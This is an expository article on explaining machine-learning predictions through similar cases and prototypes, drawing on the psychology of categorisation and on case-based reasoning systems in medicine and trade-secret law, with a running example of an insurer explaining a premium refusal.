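# Explaining individual predictions by similar cases and prototypes

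## What does it mean to explain a decision by pointing to a case?

An example-based explanation, also called a case-based explanation, accounts for a machine-learning model's output by showing one or more specific cases, such as an earlier customer, an old X-ray or a photograph of a bird. Other kinds of explanation list the factors that pushed a result up or down, or state a rule. Research on explanation by example covers lending, insurance, criminal justice, medicine and image recognition. The explanation may be for the person affected by a decision or the professional who has to act on it.

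Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage*, wrote one such explanation for a study of how people judge automated decisions. In their invented scenario, a car insurer sets monthly premiums using a computer model's prediction of how likely each driver is to have an accident and make a claim. Sarah is 35 and has driven for 17 years. She drives 800 miles a month, does 20% of her driving at night, breaks the speed limit about once every two months, and has been in one accident, which was not her fault. The insurer refuses her the cheapest premium. Its explanation begins, "This decision was based on thousands of similar cases from the past", and then describes one, a previous customer named Claire. Claire was 38 and had driven for 18 years. She drove 850 miles a month, made 25% of her trips at night, and sped occasionally. The explanation ends, "Claire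 was involved in one accident in the following year."

Sarah now knows something about Claire, but it is harder to say whether she knows why the insurer turned her down. Answering that requires defining some terms.

### Records, distances and boundaries

The insurer's model learned from training data, the records of thousands of other drivers. Each record, or instance, contains features such as the driver's age and monthly mileage, along with the outcome the model has to predict, which here is whether the driver went on to have an accident. Claire's record is one of these. Sarah is a new case, because nobody yet knows whether she will have an accident in the next year.

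To find a similar driver, a program needs a number for how far apart two records are. If each feature is a coordinate, every driver is a point in space, and the simplest measure is the straight-line distance between two points, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each feature. Sarah and Claire differ by 3 years of age, 1 year of experience, 50 miles and 5 percentage points of night driving, so the distance is √(3² + 1² + 50² + 5²), or about 50. Nearly all of that comes from the mileage, only because miles come in bigger numbers than years. If mileage were counted in hundreds of miles, night driving would dominate instead. Similarity therefore always depends on a measure that someone has to choose.

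A model that sorts people into classes divides this space into regions, and the border between two regions is the decision boundary. Binns and colleagues also wrote a counterfactual explanation for Sarah, which describes a changed version of her and not another person: she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if 10% or less of her driving had taken place at night, or if she had averaged 700 miles a month or less. Those figures tell her where the boundary runs. Claire's details do not. As Dodge (2022), in *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, points out, a given distance between two people can mean a different decision near the boundary and make no difference far away from it. (The word counterfactual has a second use. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of the field, apply it also to a real training record, the nearest one to which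 the model gives a different answer.)

Photographs don't come with columns for features like age and mileage, but a neural network turns each one, layer by layer, into a list of numbers. The space of these internal lists is the network's latent space. Two photographs of the same bird species can differ in almost every pixel and still be close together in that space. The choice of space matters for explanation because distance over the raw features describes the data and may have little to do with the model, whereas distance in latent space at least uses the model's representation.

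### The family of examples

Claire is a similar case, meaning a past instance close to the one being explained under a stated measure of distance. Most people have this kind of case in mind when they speak of explaining by example, but an insurer can also show other kinds of record.

It could show Sarah a prototype, an instance that represents a whole class or dataset, such as a typical driver in the cheapest tier. Every customer who asked would see the same prototype, because it summarises the class. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, see prototypes as useful for marking where the data are dense, since the model's prediction may be unreliable for a new customer who lies far from every prototype. But Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, argued that prototypes alone rarely convey the gist of complex data, and they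 added criticisms, instances that the chosen prototypes represent badly. If the prototypes were typical safe drivers, a criticism could be a nurse who works permanent night shifts, drives mostly after dark and has never made a claim.

An influential example is the training instance whose removal or reweighting would change the prediction most. It need not resemble Sarah. One unusual record in a sparse region of the data can shift the decision boundary and so change the predictions for people with quite different habits. Sarah would probably find such a record baffling as an explanation, even if the insurer had identified it correctly.

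Part-prototypes represent a piece of the input instead of the whole. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier around them. Their network compares patches of a new photograph with patches from training images, so it can match a bird's head to the head of one clay-coloured sparrow and its wing bars to those of another. Each learned prototype is a vector in latent space, and training ties that vector to a real patch so that people can look at it. Karolczak and Stefanowski want part-prototypes for tables of personal data too, where a part might be an income between $15,000 and $25,000 combined with debts above $5,000. They report that no existing design discovers such parts on its own across different kinds of table.

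### When the comparison takes place

The insurer's model may never have compared Sarah with anybody. Most models use the training data to set their parameters, then calculate each prediction without consulting that data again. An explanation by example is then post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure searches the records for a similar case. Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, described an early way of doing this for neural networks and decision trees. They used the trained model to measure distance, so two patients counted as similar when the model treated them similarly.

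Other models classify by comparison. The oldest and simplest is k-nearest neighbours, which keeps the training records, finds a small number, k, that are closest to the new case, and takes the majority outcome among them. If the insurer used this method and Claire was among the k, her record was used directly to compute Sarah's result. A more modern example is the bird classifier of Chen and colleagues, which classifies an image by adding up weighted similarity scores between patches of the image and prototypes. The prototypes it displays are the ones that produced the scores.

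The two designs differ in their prospects for faithfulness, which is how far an explanation reflects what the model did. (User studies sometimes call this soundness.) Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) insists on keeping the two apart and gives an example where confusing them does harm. A judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with any other combination. The judge cannot detect the fault by reading more carefully, because anyone who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

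Jacovi and Goldberg extend the warning to models that supposedly explain themselves. They think the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other, and they cite attention mechanisms (components of language models that weight some words over others), which researchers first took for built-in explanations and later came to doubt. They also expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and they call for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. Faithfulness is still hard to test. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, researchers still rely on indirect measures based on different assumptions, and the results can change from one task or model to the next.

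### Evidence, precedent or report

An insurer might mean three things by citing Claire. It might be offering her as evidence that Sarah may have an accident, since Claire is a driver much like Sarah and had one. It might be citing her as a precedent, since it refused Claire the cheapest premium and treats like cases alike. Or it might be reporting that its model relied partly on Claire's record. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false.

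The wording gives Claire's outcome, which supports reading the case as evidence, but the evidence is weak. Leake (2022), in *Case-Based Explanation*, a reply to Dodge, notes that reasoning from cases depends on similar problems having similar solutions, and that accidents are too much a matter of chance for that. Sarah can learn very little from one driver's bad year. Leake expects cases to work better in property valuation, where similar houses do fetch similar prices. The "thousands of similar cases" could be much better evidence if the insurer disclosed how many of those drivers had accidents, but it doesn't. Another explanation that Dodge quotes, from a system that predicts reoffending, does include such a figure. The training set held ten people identical to a defendant named Iliana, and six of them reoffended.

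Claire also differs from Sarah in ways that the insurer leaves Sarah to work out. Binns and colleagues wrote another version of the explanation that lists the factors in Sarah's result. In it, night driving and mileage raise the predicted risk, while age and experience lower it. Claire has slightly more of all four, so some of the differences would raise her predicted risk relative to Sarah's and others would lower it. The explanation also omits whether Claire, like Sarah, had an accident before that year. *Comparables XAI* (2026) describes how appraisers pick comparable properties and then adjust each price for the differences, and proposes that explanations by example do the same. Case-based reasoning, the older problem-solving method from which these explanations descend, also includes an adjustment step. It retrieves a similar old problem, reuses the solution, revises it to fit and retains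 the result. Dodge notes that case-based explanation includes only retrieval and reuse.

A precedent is a decision, and here the explanation has nothing to offer. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) traces explanation by example to the idea that similar cases deserve similar treatment, and compares it to the way common-law lawyers cite earlier rulings, both those that went the same way and those that went the other way on similar facts. Sarah never learns what premium Claire paid. Perhaps the insurer refused Claire as well. Or perhaps Claire enjoyed the cheapest rate and the insurer regretted it, in which case Sarah could cite her as a precedent against the refusal. The accident settles nothing either way, because it records what happened to Claire on the road and not what the insurer decided about her. (With a model trained on past decisions, such as which loans a bank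 approved, the recorded outcome would itself be a decision, and a cited case would come much closer to a precedent.)

Even a real precedent would show only that the insurer was consistent, and the insurer could be consistently wrong. Researchers are not always careful about this distinction. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, describe similar past examples as both support and justification for a recommendation. Dodge denies that a case can justify anything, and illustrates this with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly said that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. His answer describes banks, whereas "I wanted the money" would have given his motive, and a justification would have had to show why it was good for him to want it.

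The remaining reading is that Claire's case reports what the model relied on, as the opening words, "This decision was based on", suggest. In a loose sense those words could be true of almost any model, since thousands of records went into its training, but that doesn't show that Claire's record in particular mattered. Binns and colleagues deliberately chose styles of explanation that fit any learning algorithm, and defined the case-based style as showing the training case most similar to the decision being explained. The insurer could therefore send Sarah the same paragraph whether its model looked up Claire's record or never compared drivers. The study used no model, and the researchers said they were concerned with how different kinds of information affect people's sense of justice, not with faithfulness.

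Dodge concludes that designers should avoid explanation by similar cases unless the model is a nearest-neighbour method or something close to it, because otherwise the explanation implies a structure that the model lacks. Leake thinks this is too strict. In his view, a similar case explains something about the model's process if the search for it uses the same factors as the model, as in the method of Caruana and colleagues. Even a case picked without regard to the model can give some assurance about the answer, he thinks, provided that similar cases in that field tend to have similar outcomes. Leake's position seems more reasonable, but it does not justify the paragraph about Claire, because Sarah cannot tell how the insurer found Claire.

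## Why do explanations by example feel natural?

Sarah can easily follow the paragraph about Claire, even if she may not be able to tell how the insurer found her. Writers on explanation by example often attribute that ease to human psychology. Poché and colleagues argue that people already reason from past experience, as when someone starting a new video game relies on games they have played before. They conclude that a similar case should be an intuitive explanation. This argument conflates the claim that people categorise things by similarity with the claim that people will therefore understand how a model categorises things if they see examples. Psychologists have tested the first claim for more than half a century and it holds up fairly well, but the second does not follow from it.

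### Summaries of what people have seen

Early laboratory studies of categorisation tended to use categories with strict definitions, such as "all red triangles". Posner and Keele (1968), in *On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas*, used categories without strict definitions. They started from a few arrangements of dots, such as a triangle, and made variations on each by moving every dot a random distance. Participants learned to sort the variations without seeing the originals. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they later classified the originals more accurately than new variations, and almost as accurately as the variations they had practised on.

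People seemed to average the patterns into a prototype and judge new patterns against it. In their abstract, which Psychology Software Tools reprints, Posner and Keele left open whether people form the average while learning or only when they first see the original pattern. A prototype in this sense is a mental summary and may match nothing anyone has seen, whereas an insurer that shows Sarah a prototype will usually show her a real driver.

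Everyday categories barely have definitions either. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, asked 400 psychology students to list the attributes of ordinary objects from six categories, including furniture, fruit and vehicles, with 20 objects in each. In four of the categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 members, and in the other two none did. The attribute common to all the fruit was "you eat it", which is also true of other foods. As in a family, different pairs of members shared different attributes.

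Rosch and Mervis then gave each attribute a score equal to the number of members that had it, and added up the scores for each object. Objects with high totals tended to be those that other people had rated as the best examples of the category. On this account, a chair is a better example of furniture than a telephone because it shares more attributes with other furniture.

### Memories of particular cases

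Exemplar theory explains classification without a stored summary of each category. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that a new item calls to mind individual items stored in memory, called exemplars, and that people choose a category according to the ones that come to mind. This can explain Posner and Keele's result without a mental average, because the original pattern resembles more of the stored variations than any other pattern does. People also forget practised patterns faster than they lose the ability to classify new ones, which earlier researchers had taken as evidence of a separate, longer-lasting summary. Medin and Schaffer showed that the same difference could arise if the stored items became harder to tell apart. In their calculation with made-up categories, predicted accuracy started at 91% for both a practised pattern and a new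 one, then fell to 63% for the practised pattern and 69% for the new one.

Their theory calculates the overall similarity of two items by multiplying their similarities on each feature. A matching feature gets a value of 1, and a differing feature gets a value between 0 and 1. A single value near zero therefore makes the overall similarity low, however well the other features match. Medin and Schaffer give the example of a mannequin, which resembles a human being in many ways but which nobody would call human.

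The rule led to a prediction that prototype theory could not make. In their second experiment, 32 people learned to sort nine cards into two categories, A and B. The cards showed geometric shapes that varied in colour, form, size and number. One A card shared three of its four features with the A prototype but differed from two B cards by only one feature. Another A card shared only two features with the prototype, but it differed from two other A cards by one feature, and no B card was that close. People made more errors on the first card, an average of 4.9 against 3.3, although it should have been easier to learn if they were comparing each card with a prototype. On a later test the difference was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant, and 13 of the 32 participants never sorted all nine cards without a mistake.

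Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991), in *Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task*, found a similar effect in experts. They showed doctors photographs of skin disorders and later asked them to diagnose new ones. The doctors did better when the case they had already seen of the same disorder looked like the new one than when it looked different. General knowledge of the disorder can't account for this, because both groups of cases had the same diagnoses. The finding doesn't fit well with Karolczak and Stefanowski's claim that "illness scripts", or mental prototypes of how a disease typically presents, drive clinical reasoning. Doctors may well have such prototypes, but individual patients they have seen also influence their diagnoses.

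### How attention changes similarity

Nosofsky (1986), in *Attention, Similarity, and the Identification–Categorization Relationship*, developed Medin and Schaffer's theory into the generalized context model. It has three steps. The first gives the distance between a new item i and a stored exemplar j:

d(i, j) = c · (Σₘ wₘ |xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ|ʳ)^(1/r)

Here xᵢₘ is the value of item i on feature m, and wₘ is the share of the person's attention that the feature receives, so the weights add up to 1. The constant c stands for how sharply the person tells items apart. Setting r to 2 gives a weighted version of the straight-line distance between Sarah and Claire. Setting it to 1 simply adds up the weighted differences, which suits features that people can attend to separately. Similarity then falls exponentially with distance:

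s(i, j) = e^(−d(i, j))

An identical exemplar has a similarity of 1, and a distant one has a similarity close to 0. Finally, the probability that the person puts the item in category A is its total similarity to the exemplars of A, divided by its total similarity to all the exemplars:

P(A | i) = Σ s(i, a) / Σ s(i, k)

where a runs over the exemplars of A and k over those of every category. (The full model also allows for a bias towards one answer.) When r is 1, the exponential of a sum of differences equals a product with one term for each feature, which gives Medin and Schaffer's multiplication rule.

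Suppose an underwriter who remembers four earlier drivers has to classify Sarah, who drives 800 miles a month and does 20% of her driving at night. Mileage is in hundreds of miles, night driving is in tens of percentage points, and c and r are both 1. The last two columns give each earlier driver's similarity to Sarah when the underwriter gives three-quarters of their attention to one feature and a quarter to the other.

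| Remembered driver | Outcome | Attention mostly on night driving | Attention mostly on mileage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 miles, 20% at night | No accident | 0.607 | 0.223 |
| 600 miles, 10% at night | No accident | 0.287 | 0.174 |
| 800 miles, 40% at night | Accident | 0.223 | 0.607 |
| 900 miles, 40% at night | Accident | 0.174 | 0.287 |

An underwriter who thinks mainly about night driving gets a total of 0.894 for the drivers without accidents and 0.397 for the others. The probability of placing Sarah among the safe drivers is 0.894 / 1.291, or about 69%. If the underwriter thinks mainly about mileage instead, the totals swap and the probability drops to 31%, even though the four remembered people and Sarah's habits are the same.

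In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky used the errors people made in telling 16 stimuli apart to work out how similar the stimuli looked to them. He then predicted how people would sort the same stimuli in four categorisation tasks. The predictions were accurate only if he assumed that people shifted their attention to suit each task, which changed how similar any two stimuli were.

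### An unsettled dispute

Medin and Schaffer's nine cards became a standard test, and exemplar models usually did better on it than prototype models. In *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model*, Smith and Minda (2000) reviewed thirty sets of results and questioned what this success meant. The cards in each category have little in common, and there are so few that participants can memorise them, which favours any theory based on remembered cases. A prototype model with some memorising added could also account for the results. In Smith and Minda's earlier experiments, which used larger and more coherent categories, prototype models described early learning better.

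Other psychologists think that people often use rules. Nosofsky himself, with Palmeri and McKinley (1994), showed that a model in which people find a simple rule and memorise the exceptions could explain many of the same findings. Medin and Schaffer had seen signs of something like this in their first experiment. Participants seemed to have noticed that cards differing only in position belonged to opposite categories, and to have applied this to new cards. Mixed accounts combine rules with memory for cases, or propose a separate mental system for each.

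Experiments with abstract shapes may also be a poor guide to everyday judgement. Wills, in *Models of Categorization*, writes that the formal models mostly deal with adults sorting abstract visual forms when prior knowledge is unlikely to help much. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks and cognitive models*, instead used more than 500,000 human judgements of 10,000 photographs. With image features taken from neural networks, simple prototype models could perform about as well as exemplar models.

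People also use what they know about causes to categorise familiar things. The *Open Encyclopedia* notes that people know a chocolate cake contains chocolate but a birthday cake does not contain birthdays. On this view, categories are something like small theories, in which wings matter to being a bird partly because they explain flight. People probably categorise in all of these ways, depending on the task. The psychology of categorisation does not clearly settle whether an insurer should show Sarah a typical safe driver or one similar to her, like Claire.

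### From sorting things to understanding a model

In all these experiments, people sorted items by their own sense of similarity. Sarah is trying to work out how a model sorted her, and its weights may be nothing like hers. She also sees only one driver and gets no feedback, whereas Medin and Schaffer's participants could go through the cards up to 16 times and learned after every answer whether they were right.

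The philosopher Nelson Goodman (1972) argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* that we learn almost nothing from hearing that two things are similar unless we know in what respect. In his example of luggage at an airport check-in, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the bags, the pilot cares more about their weight, and the passengers care about where the bags are going and who owns them. Each would group the bags differently without being wrong.

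People who look at an example usually assume, without noticing, that a particular shared feature explains the prediction. Poché and colleagues describe a person who sees that two objects are both red and round, and assumes that the colour matters when the model used the shape. In the underwriter's table, the driver with 800 miles a month matches Sarah exactly on mileage, so she might well conclude that mileage decided her result, but the match would look the same if the model ignored mileage.

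A closer match doesn't solve this, and may make it worse. Claire is close to Sarah in age, experience, mileage and night driving, so any of these could be the reason for choosing Claire. The best possible match would be a driver identical to Sarah in every recorded feature, but Sarah couldn't learn from that match which features the model used.

The respect in which people compare things also changes with the setting. The *Open Encyclopedia* cites a study in which people judged grey to be more like white than black when thinking about hair, but more like black than white when thinking about clouds. A distance formula with fixed weights gives the same answer for both. A person who reads "similar" next to a driving record, a medical scan or a loan application may have a different comparison in mind each time.

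Human similarity can even depend on the order of the comparison. Amos Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, found that most people preferred the statement that North Korea is similar to China to the statement that China is similar to North Korea. He proposed that the similarity of a to b is

s(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

where A and B are the features of a and b, and f measures how prominent a set of features is. The features they share add to the similarity, and the features that only one of them has subtract from it. If people focus on the subject of the sentence, α is larger than β, and the subject's own distinctive features count for more. People know more about China, so making China the subject subtracts more. A straight-line distance can't behave like this, since Sarah is exactly as far from Claire as Claire is from Sarah. An unusual driver may seem quite like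 a well-known typical one, while the typical driver doesn't seem much like her, although the program has a single number for both.

People don't always misread examples. Sarah could interpret the comparison more reliably if the insurer named the features that made Claire similar and gave their weights, and a reader who knows the field may guess correctly which similarities mattered. Experiments with users of AI systems would have to establish how often people go wrong in practice. But the psychology suggests that an example can feel convincing regardless of its faithfulness because readers make the comparison themselves, using features that already seem important to them, so the result is likely to make sense to them.

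### The argument for prototypes

Karolczak and Stefanowski make one of the fullest cases that examples suit the way people think. They believe prototypes should accompany the usual explanations of models for tabular data, which tend to list how much each feature counted. They argue that people classify things by comparing them with a "mental centroid" for each category, so they have to translate an explanation based on decision boundaries. They also use Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, effortful thinking. They say that recognising a prototype is fast, while weighing a list of features is slow, and that people who find the list too taxing may stop checking and trust the answer.

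Karolczak and Stefanowski credit the idea of a mental centroid to Eleanor Rosch, but her claim was more limited. In *Principles of Categorization*, she wrote that her principles concerned the categories of a culture and were not meant as "a model of how categories are processed" in people's minds. She separated the finding that some members of a category are more typical than others from claims about the role of prototypes in thinking and learning, and she saw little evidence for those claims. Rosch and Mervis had said much the same of their own study. Medin and Schaffer's experiments challenged the theories in which people do compare each item with a prototype. Karolczak and Stefanowski therefore assume one side of an unresolved dispute.

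They also expect prototypes to make people more careful. If the model's prototype of a risky borrower clashes with a loan officer's own idea of one, the surprise should prompt the officer to look more closely. This could work when the officer's idea is sound. But in the same argument they worry that people's mental images rest on biased assumptions, and they offer the model's prototype as a way to correct those images. An officer who notices a clash can't tell from the prototype alone which of the two needs correcting, and if both are wrong in the same way, nothing prompts the officer to check.

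Karolczak and Stefanowski ran no experiments on this themselves, but they cite other studies, including one in which people preferred examples to feature lists, and understood them better, for images, text and audio. Tables of personal data are not among these formats, and Karolczak and Stefanowski admit that tables are harder to take in. People can recognise a photograph at a glance, but they have to read a record with 500 columns one value at a time. Karolczak and Stefanowski therefore consider part-prototypes the most promising approach, because people would have to take in only a few related values at once. They acknowledge that the cognitive benefits remain largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings.

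## What did case-based systems in law and medicine establish?

From the 1980s on, researchers built programs that diagnosed patients or generated legal arguments using earlier cases. These programs had to use a similar case, not just display it, to reach an answer or build an argument about the new one. Their designers therefore had to decide which similarities mattered and how to handle the differences.

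### The cycle of case-based reasoning

In their survey *Case-Based Reasoning*, Aamodt and Plaza (1994) divided the method into four steps. Their opening example is a doctor who examines a patient and remembers another with similar symptoms from two weeks earlier. A case-based program first retrieves the most similar earlier case. It then reuses the old solution, either copying it or adapting it to the new problem. Next it revises the result by testing it and repairing any faults. Finally it retains whatever may help with later problems, including its failures.

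CHEF, a cooking program, illustrates the last two steps. It ran each new recipe through an internal model of cooking. When the model predicted that the dish would fail, CHEF worked out the cause, added steps to prevent it, and stored the failure to avoid the same problem next time. Revision is slower in medicine, where a treatment may take months to succeed or fail. A medical program can store the case in the meantime, but has to mark it as unevaluated.

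Dodge observed that case-based explanations stop after retrieval and reuse. Sarah's does too, and even the reuse is doubtful if the explanation was post-hoc. Nobody tests whether Claire's outcome applies to Sarah, and the insurer learns nothing if it doesn't.

Aamodt and Plaza would not have considered Claire's record a typical case either. They expected a case to contain rich information with some internal structure, and thought a list of feature values with a class label was too simple. They grouped methods that use such lists separately as instance-based reasoning, which needs many records to make up for its lack of background knowledge. The k-nearest neighbours method fits that description.

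### Diagnosing patients from earlier ones

PROTOS, which Ray Bareiss and Bruce Porter built at the University of Texas, diagnosed hearing disorders. It stored earlier patients under diagnostic categories and ranked those in each category by how typical they were. It therefore combined remembered exemplars with a notion of the typical member, though psychologists had usually treated these as rival accounts of categorisation.

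In Aamodt and Plaza's description of PROTOS, each feature of a new patient could point to a category or to a particular earlier patient. The program combined these pointers to find candidates, beginning with the most typical patients in a category. For features that did not match, it searched a network of general knowledge for a relation between a finding in the new patient and a different finding in the old one. It then chose the earlier patient whose similarity to the new one had the strongest explanation. If even that match was weak, it followed links to neighbouring cases that differed in only a few features. Each feature of a stored case also had a rating for its importance to the diagnosis.

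PROTOS got all of its general knowledge from an expert. When a finding was unfamiliar, PROTOS prompted the user to explain how it related to the existing network. The user could then see why two patients with different findings counted as alike, a reason missing from the paragraph about Claire. PROTOS gave the new patient the old patient's diagnosis without adapting it, which Aamodt and Plaza call a trivial type of reuse.

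CASEY, built by Phyllis Koton at MIT, made much more use of the solution to the earlier case. It worked alongside an existing program, thorough but slow, that diagnosed heart failure from a detailed causal model. For each patient, CASEY stored the findings, the diagnosis and a causal explanation linking the two. For a new patient, it used the causal model to identify internal states of the disease that could explain the findings, then searched mainly for earlier patients with the same states. Two patients with different symptoms could therefore match if the same underlying problem explained both sets of symptoms.

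CASEY then adapted the old explanation to the new patient, using rules for handling particular differences. Such a rule might remove a symptom that the new patient lacked, provided that other evidence still supported the same state. If no earlier case led to a correct solution, CASEY ran the full causal model and stored the result as a new case. Using an earlier case mainly saved time, and the resulting explanation was a causal account of the new patient's illness.

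Aamodt and Plaza describe how both programs worked, but not how accurate their diagnoses were or whether doctors found the explanations useful. The practical results in their survey come from engineering. At General Dynamics, a case-based program helped shipbuilders select and fit valves when the standard procedures did not apply. It replaced a rule-based program that had proved brittle and hard to maintain. Over about ten months, the company handled 20,000 such problems for roughly 10% less than it would have cost to handle them manually, saving $240,000. This is good evidence that old cases can help people solve problems, though it doesn't show that the cases explained anything.

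### Arguing a trade-secret dispute

Lawyers on both sides of a dispute cite earlier cases, so a program that finds only the closest one would be of limited use. Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley's HYPO produced arguments for each side in American trade-secret disputes, where a plaintiff accuses a defendant of misusing confidential information. HYPO described disputes by dimensions, which are aspects that can favour a side more or less strongly. One dimension was the plaintiff's security, which ranged from minimal measures to restrictions on its own employees' movements. Another was the number of outsiders the plaintiff had told, since a widely shared secret is harder to defend.

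*A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* (Prakken and Ratsma, 2022) gives a small example in this style, with two decided cases and a new dispute.

| | First precedent | Second precedent | New dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the defendant got the secret | Deceived the plaintiff | Bribed an employee | Bribed an employee |
| Plaintiff's security | Restricted entry by visitors | Minimal | Controlled access to premises |
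| Outsiders whom the plaintiff told | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Information available elsewhere | Yes | Yes | No |
| Product open to reverse engineering | No | No | Yes |
| Winner | Plaintiff | Defendant | Undecided |

The plaintiff in the new dispute can begin by citing the first precedent, in which the plaintiff also took real security measures and won despite having told twice as many outsiders. The defendant can distinguish that precedent by pointing out differences that weaken the comparison. The earlier defendant had deceived the plaintiff, the earlier plaintiff had stricter security, and nobody could have learned that secret by taking the product apart. The defendant can also cite the second precedent as a counterexample, because that defendant won despite the bribery, against a plaintiff who had told only five people. The plaintiff can then distinguish the second precedent, because the earlier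 plaintiff had hardly protected its information, which was also available elsewhere.

CATO, a later program by Vincent Aleven and Ashley, described disputes by factors instead of dimensions, as Wyner, Bench-Capon and Atkinson explain. A factor is a fact that is either present or absent and favours one side. Using factors loses some detail, because "disclosed to outsiders" applies whether five people were told or twenty. But quantities are awkward to handle in formal models of argument, as Bench-Capon discusses in *Some Observations on Modelling Case Based Reasoning With Formal Argument Models*.

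CATO's main addition was a hierarchy linking specific factors to more abstract ones, which gave each side new ways to argue about a distinction. If the defendant objects that the new dispute involved no deception, for example, the plaintiff can downplay the difference because bribing an employee is also a questionable way to get a secret. The plaintiff can also argue that the first precedent already dealt with a similar kind of weakness, because information that people can find elsewhere and information they can get by reverse engineering are both available without wrongdoing. HYPO and CATO avoid Goodman's objection to bare claims of similarity because, for every comparison, they specify the respect in which two cases are alike, and the other side can dispute it.

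### When one case settles another

HYPO and CATO help people argue but leave the decision open. The philosopher John Horty worked out when earlier decisions leave a court no choice. His rule formalises a fortiori reasoning, in which a conclusion that held in one case must hold in another where the grounds for it are at least as strong. Suppose that X is the set of factors in a decided case and Y the set in a new one. Let s be the side that won the first case, let t be its opponent, and let Xˢ be the factors in X that favour s. The earlier decision forces a decision for s in the new case if

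Xˢ ⊆ Yˢ and Yᵗ ⊆ Xᵗ

The new case must contain every factor that helped the winning side in the earlier case, and no factors against that side that were absent from the earlier case.

*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) uses a precedent with three factors. The plaintiff had taken security measures, which favours the plaintiff. Others could reverse-engineer the product and the plaintiff had disclosed the secret, which both favour the defendant. The plaintiff won. If another plaintiff took security measures and disclosed the secret, but nobody could reverse-engineer the product, that plaintiff would have a stronger case and must win too. Three factors allow eight combinations. The precedent settles the four that include security measures and leaves the court free to decide the other four either way.

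If the court nevertheless decides the second dispute for the defendant, its decisions become inconsistent. A third dispute with the same facts as either of the first two would have to be decided for both sides.

Horty later extended the rule to dimensions, so that it applies when the new case is at least as favourable to the earlier winner on every dimension. In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (2024), van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues illustrate this with judgements of whether convicted people are likely to reoffend. They assume that the risk falls with age and rises with the number of earlier offences. An official who has judged a 30-year-old with five earlier offences to be high-risk must then judge a 24-year-old with ten to be high-risk too.

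Unlike a distance measure, this kind of comparison uses only the direction in which each feature counts. The precedent still applies to a 20-year-old with 15 earlier offences, who is far from the 30-year-old. It does not apply to a 31-year-old with six, who is very close, because one of the two differences favours the opposite outcome. Measuring mileage in miles or in hundreds of miles therefore gives the same result.

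Suppose the insurer had refused Claire the cheapest premium, and Sarah wants to know whether it must therefore refuse her too. Sarah drives less than Claire and makes fewer of her trips at night, which favours her, but she is also younger and less experienced, which counts against her. Under Horty's rule, the refusal for Claire therefore does not determine the decision for Sarah, even though Claire is a close match on all these features.

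The rule can also go wrong because it treats each feature separately. van Woerkom and colleagues repeat an example about jogging, in which rain and heat are each a reason to stay at home, but together might be a reason to go out. Prakken and Ratsma point out that blood pressure has no single direction, since it can indicate disease when it is either too high or too low. In law, courts also contradict each other. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) argues that the consistency Horty assumes can be unrealistic for case law, and that a model should consider which court made each decision and that court's place in the hierarchy.

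### Training data as precedents

Prakken and Ratsma used this theory to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. They treat each training record as a precedent and its recorded outcome as the verdict. Their method requires the training data, the model's prediction and the direction in which each feature influences the outcome, but not access to the model's internals.

The explanation takes the form of a game between a defender of the prediction and an opponent. The defender begins by citing a record that had the predicted outcome and as few differences as possible that weaken the comparison. The opponent points out those differences and cites counterexamples, and the defender tries to answer them. Suppose a model has predicted a win for the plaintiff in the new trade-secret dispute, and the players use factors. The defender cites the first precedent, then argues that bribery can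 stand in for deception and reverse engineering for availability elsewhere. If both substitutions are acceptable, the modified precedent has the same factors as the new dispute and forces a decision for the plaintiff. The user learns what they would have to accept for the prediction to follow from precedent, and can reject it if the substitutions seem wrong.

Prakken and Ratsma's method shows how someone could justify a prediction by a separate standard. They say plainly that it does not show how the model reached the prediction. The defender can always win if there is any suitable record to cite, because the rules allow the defender to dismiss a difference as unimportant without giving a reason. The existence of a successful defence is therefore not evidence that the prediction is right, and the user has to look at how good the defender's replies are.

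In experiments without human users, Prakken and Ratsma applied the method to data on telecom customers who might cancel their contracts, mushrooms that might be poisonous, and applicants to master's programmes. They set the direction of each feature from its correlation with the outcome. Depending on the dataset, an average of 77 to 106 records tied as the best precedent for a case, so the choice of which to show was fairly arbitrary. For more than 90% of the cases in every dataset, the best precedent had no relevant differences from the case, which left the players almost nothing to argue about.

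They also tested the method on the predictions of actual models. For the applicants, it found a precedent without relevant differences for 95% of the model's correct predictions and 69% of its mistakes, so the lack of such a precedent would have given a user some warning. For the telecom customers, the figures were 97% and 94%, so a user who saw such a precedent would have learned almost nothing about whether the model was right.

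This happened partly because records in the telecom data often conflict. Prakken and Ratsma found that for more than half of the customers, another customer's record forced the opposite outcome. In a random sample of 500 customers, this was true of only 16%. Larger datasets contain more exceptional people, and each exception can conflict with many ordinary records.

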